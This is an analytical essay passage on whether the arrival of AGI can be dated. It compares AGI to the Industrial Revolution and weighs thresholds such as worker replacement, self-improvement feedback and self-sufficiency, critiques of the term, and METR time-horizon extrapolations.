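Textbooks commonly date Britain's Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to about 1840, though nothing decisive happened in 1760. Thomas Newcomen had built a working steam engine by 1712, James Watt patented his improved version in 1769, and the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830. A historian of invention may prefer an earlier start than a historian of wages, but neither would choose 1500 or 1950, and their disagreement doesn't make either doubt that the revolution happened.

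Historians also know what came next. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%, and that it was remarkable because growth was sustained for decades. Nobody could have recognised that from one year's figures. The term "Industrial Revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s.

Andrew Conner, Milan's correspondent, imagines people in the 19th century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines soon became far better than people at digging holes and bending metal. A dishwasher washes about as well as a person but saves time, while people still do most of the work of making clothes. Conner concludes that it is meaningless to ask when machines outperformed humans at mechanical tasks. That goes a little too far, because although there is no single date, each task has its own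 rough one, and a historian can say when most of the important tasks changed.

### Are there natural boundaries?

The case for a non-arbitrary date would be stronger if AI passed some point at which its effects changed in kind. There are three main candidates.

**Replacing workers.** Todd's practical reason for drawing the line at the human level was that AI would then add to the supply of workers instead of remaining their tool. Simple arithmetic supports him. If people must still do 10% of the work in a job, each person can support ten times the previous output, or 100 times if they must do only 1%. The number of available people stops limiting output only when their share of the work reaches zero.

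But workers would feel the effects well before that point. If demand stays the same, an office of 100 people needs only ten once AI does 90% of the work, so 90 people lose their jobs even though AI is still just a helpful tool for those who remain. The human share would also reach zero at different times in different occupations. In some it might never reach zero, because the law may require a person to approve the work however capable the AI is. The boundary is fairly sharp for one job, but the whole economy would take years to cross it.

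**Research without people.** AI that improves AI could start a feedback loop. Suppose that one unit of improvement lets AI produce another r units by itself, each of which leads to r more. If r is below 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

In this model, the total is 2 units when r is 0.5, 100 units when r is 0.99, and unlimited when r is 1 or more. A small change in r near 1 therefore changes the total enormously, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

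This is the best candidate for a boundary that matters, but it would be blurry in real research. The value of r could rise above 1 for a year and then fall as ideas became harder to find or computing power ran short. Narayanan and Kapoor list other bottlenecks, including slow real-world data collection and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. Nobody can measure r directly while people and AI systems work together, so observers might realise only afterwards that it had passed 1.

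Cotra's test for self-sufficiency is whether AI systems could maintain and copy themselves if every human died. It has a similar critical value, at zero population growth. If the population of machines shrank by 2% a year, it would halve in about 34 years and eventually disappear. If it grew by 2% a year, it would double in about 35 years. An observer could hardly tell the two cases apart for the first few years. Todd suggests a related milestone, AI that can automate the production of its own chips, solar panels and software, because this could lead to explosive industrial growth.

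Self-sufficiency is a poor test of general intelligence, though. Bacteria sustain themselves with little or no intelligence, and an AI that could do every office job would fail the test if it had no robots. The threshold is useful for studying whether AI could survive without humans.

So there may be real boundaries, but there are several, and AI could cross them years apart and in more than one order. Anyone who dates the age of AGI from one of them still has to explain why that one matters most.

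### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of this makes AGI a milestone. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre with which both are affiliated, says they believe AI's effects will come from long-term diffusion (the spread of a technology into ordinary use), not from sudden breakthroughs.

"AGI is not a milestone" contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapon. Everyone could see that the bomb had exploded, and it affected the war almost immediately. AGI's arrival would be neither obvious nor immediately felt, because no particular level of ability stands out and companies would need years to put the system to use. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread, since people had to develop products, train workers, reorganise firms and change laws.

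This leads Narayanan and Kapoor to reject OpenAI's definition as a test of a system. Whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI. For example, society won't let an AI run large medical experiments on people, so the AI can't do the whole job of a medical researcher, whatever its abilities. The value of work also changes. When automation makes a task cheap, people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. They therefore think people can meaningfully identify an AGI only in retrospect, once its effects are known.

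They also distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do correctly, from its power to change its surroundings, which depends on the access people give it. The same model is much more dangerous with control of a bank account than without. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI, with regulation where those reasons are too weak. This is a good argument against inferring danger from a capability score alone, but it relies on developers being able to enforce the limits they set.

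The historical argument is strong for technologies that people have to install and learn to use, but weaker for AI that could do part of that work itself, such as redesigning a firm's procedures or training its staff. Such an AI still could not pass laws or make customers trust it. Some important effects need hardly any diffusion, since a single company could use a system internally to speed up its research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and they want early-warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this risk, because a system could be an AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being an AGI.

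Their claim that a declaration of AGI is not "an actionable event" had at least one exception when they wrote it. Microsoft could have lost valuable rights after such a declaration, though only because of the terms of its contract with OpenAI at the time, not because of the technology itself.

### Should people stop using the term?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) want researchers to stop organising their field around AGI. They argue that the shared word makes researchers seem to be pursuing one goal when they are pursuing several. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it accepts and its success on tasks it has not seen before.

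They also describe a "generality debt". Developers can use the flexibility of a general tool to put off deciding what it is for, just as programmers take shortcuts that create more work later. If a hospital buys a general model to help sort emergency patients, somebody still has to decide which patients it may assess and how often it may be wrong. It would be safer to decide this before patients depend on it.

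Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, a variety of approaches, and a larger role for other disciplines and affected communities. They think disputes over what a concept means can be useful, and give privacy and fairness as examples. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

Their argument is convincing about research goals, because an engineer needs to know whether a design has succeeded. It is less relevant to whether AGI can be the name of a period. "The Industrial Revolution" is a useful name for a period, although an engineer in 1760 could not have used it as a design goal.

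Aguilera Briones keeps the term "AGI" but wants public institutions to examine who controls it. He argues that whoever sets the threshold also decides when someone can claim that AGI has arrived, which can affect company valuations and regulation. His framework consists of four questions about a definition: who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. He applied it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that only one of five families of definitions supported the claim. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the framework still needs independent testing.

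Milan complains that people now routinely call AGI poorly specified and then discuss when it will arrive. Conner replies that it is meaningful to say "AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks" and to plan for that, even if nobody notices the day it becomes true.

He is right about most planning. Suppose a ministry needs three years to set up a retraining programme and expects large job losses to begin in five to ten years, depending on how it defines them. To be ready for the earliest case, it has to start within two years, and it can do so without settling the definition. But a rule that takes effect automatically does need a settled definition. If a law requires safety tests when AI reaches a certain level, a developer has to be able to find out whether a model has reached it.

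### What the choice costs in calendar time

If AI improves quickly, even very different thresholds may be only a few years apart. METR's time horizon offers a way to estimate the gap. If the horizon doubles every D months, moving the line from tasks of length h₁ to tasks of length h₂ delays the date by

$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{h_2}{h_1}\right)$$

The table uses doubling times of four and seven months, which roughly match METR's recent and longer-term trends. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and a year is about 2,000.

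| Change in the threshold | Doublings | Delay at 4 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 8-hour to 167-hour tasks | 4.4 | 18 months | 31 months |
| from 8-hour to 2,000-hour tasks | 8.0 | 32 months | 56 months |
| from 50% to 80% success, at the same task length | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |

The last row assumes that the chance of success falls with task length at the illustrative rate used earlier, a β of 0.6.

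On these figures, someone who sets the threshold for AGI at a day's work and someone who sets it at a year's work would disagree about the date by less than five years. Historians would hardly notice that gap, but it would matter a great deal to a government that needed those years to prepare.

The calculation assumes that the trend continues far beyond the tasks METR can measure reliably, and that all the necessary abilities improve together. If a definition requires all of them, the date depends on the slowest. Suppose a system's horizon for software reaches 8 hours and doubles every four months, while its horizon for work that depends on lasting memory is only 1 hour and doubles once a year. The software horizon reaches 167 hours in 18 months. The memory horizon needs 7.4 doublings to get there, which takes more than seven years.

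Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's time horizon doubled almost six times, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Memory storage therefore had no doubling time to extrapolate, and the software trend was the wrong basis for predicting when AI would learn on the job.
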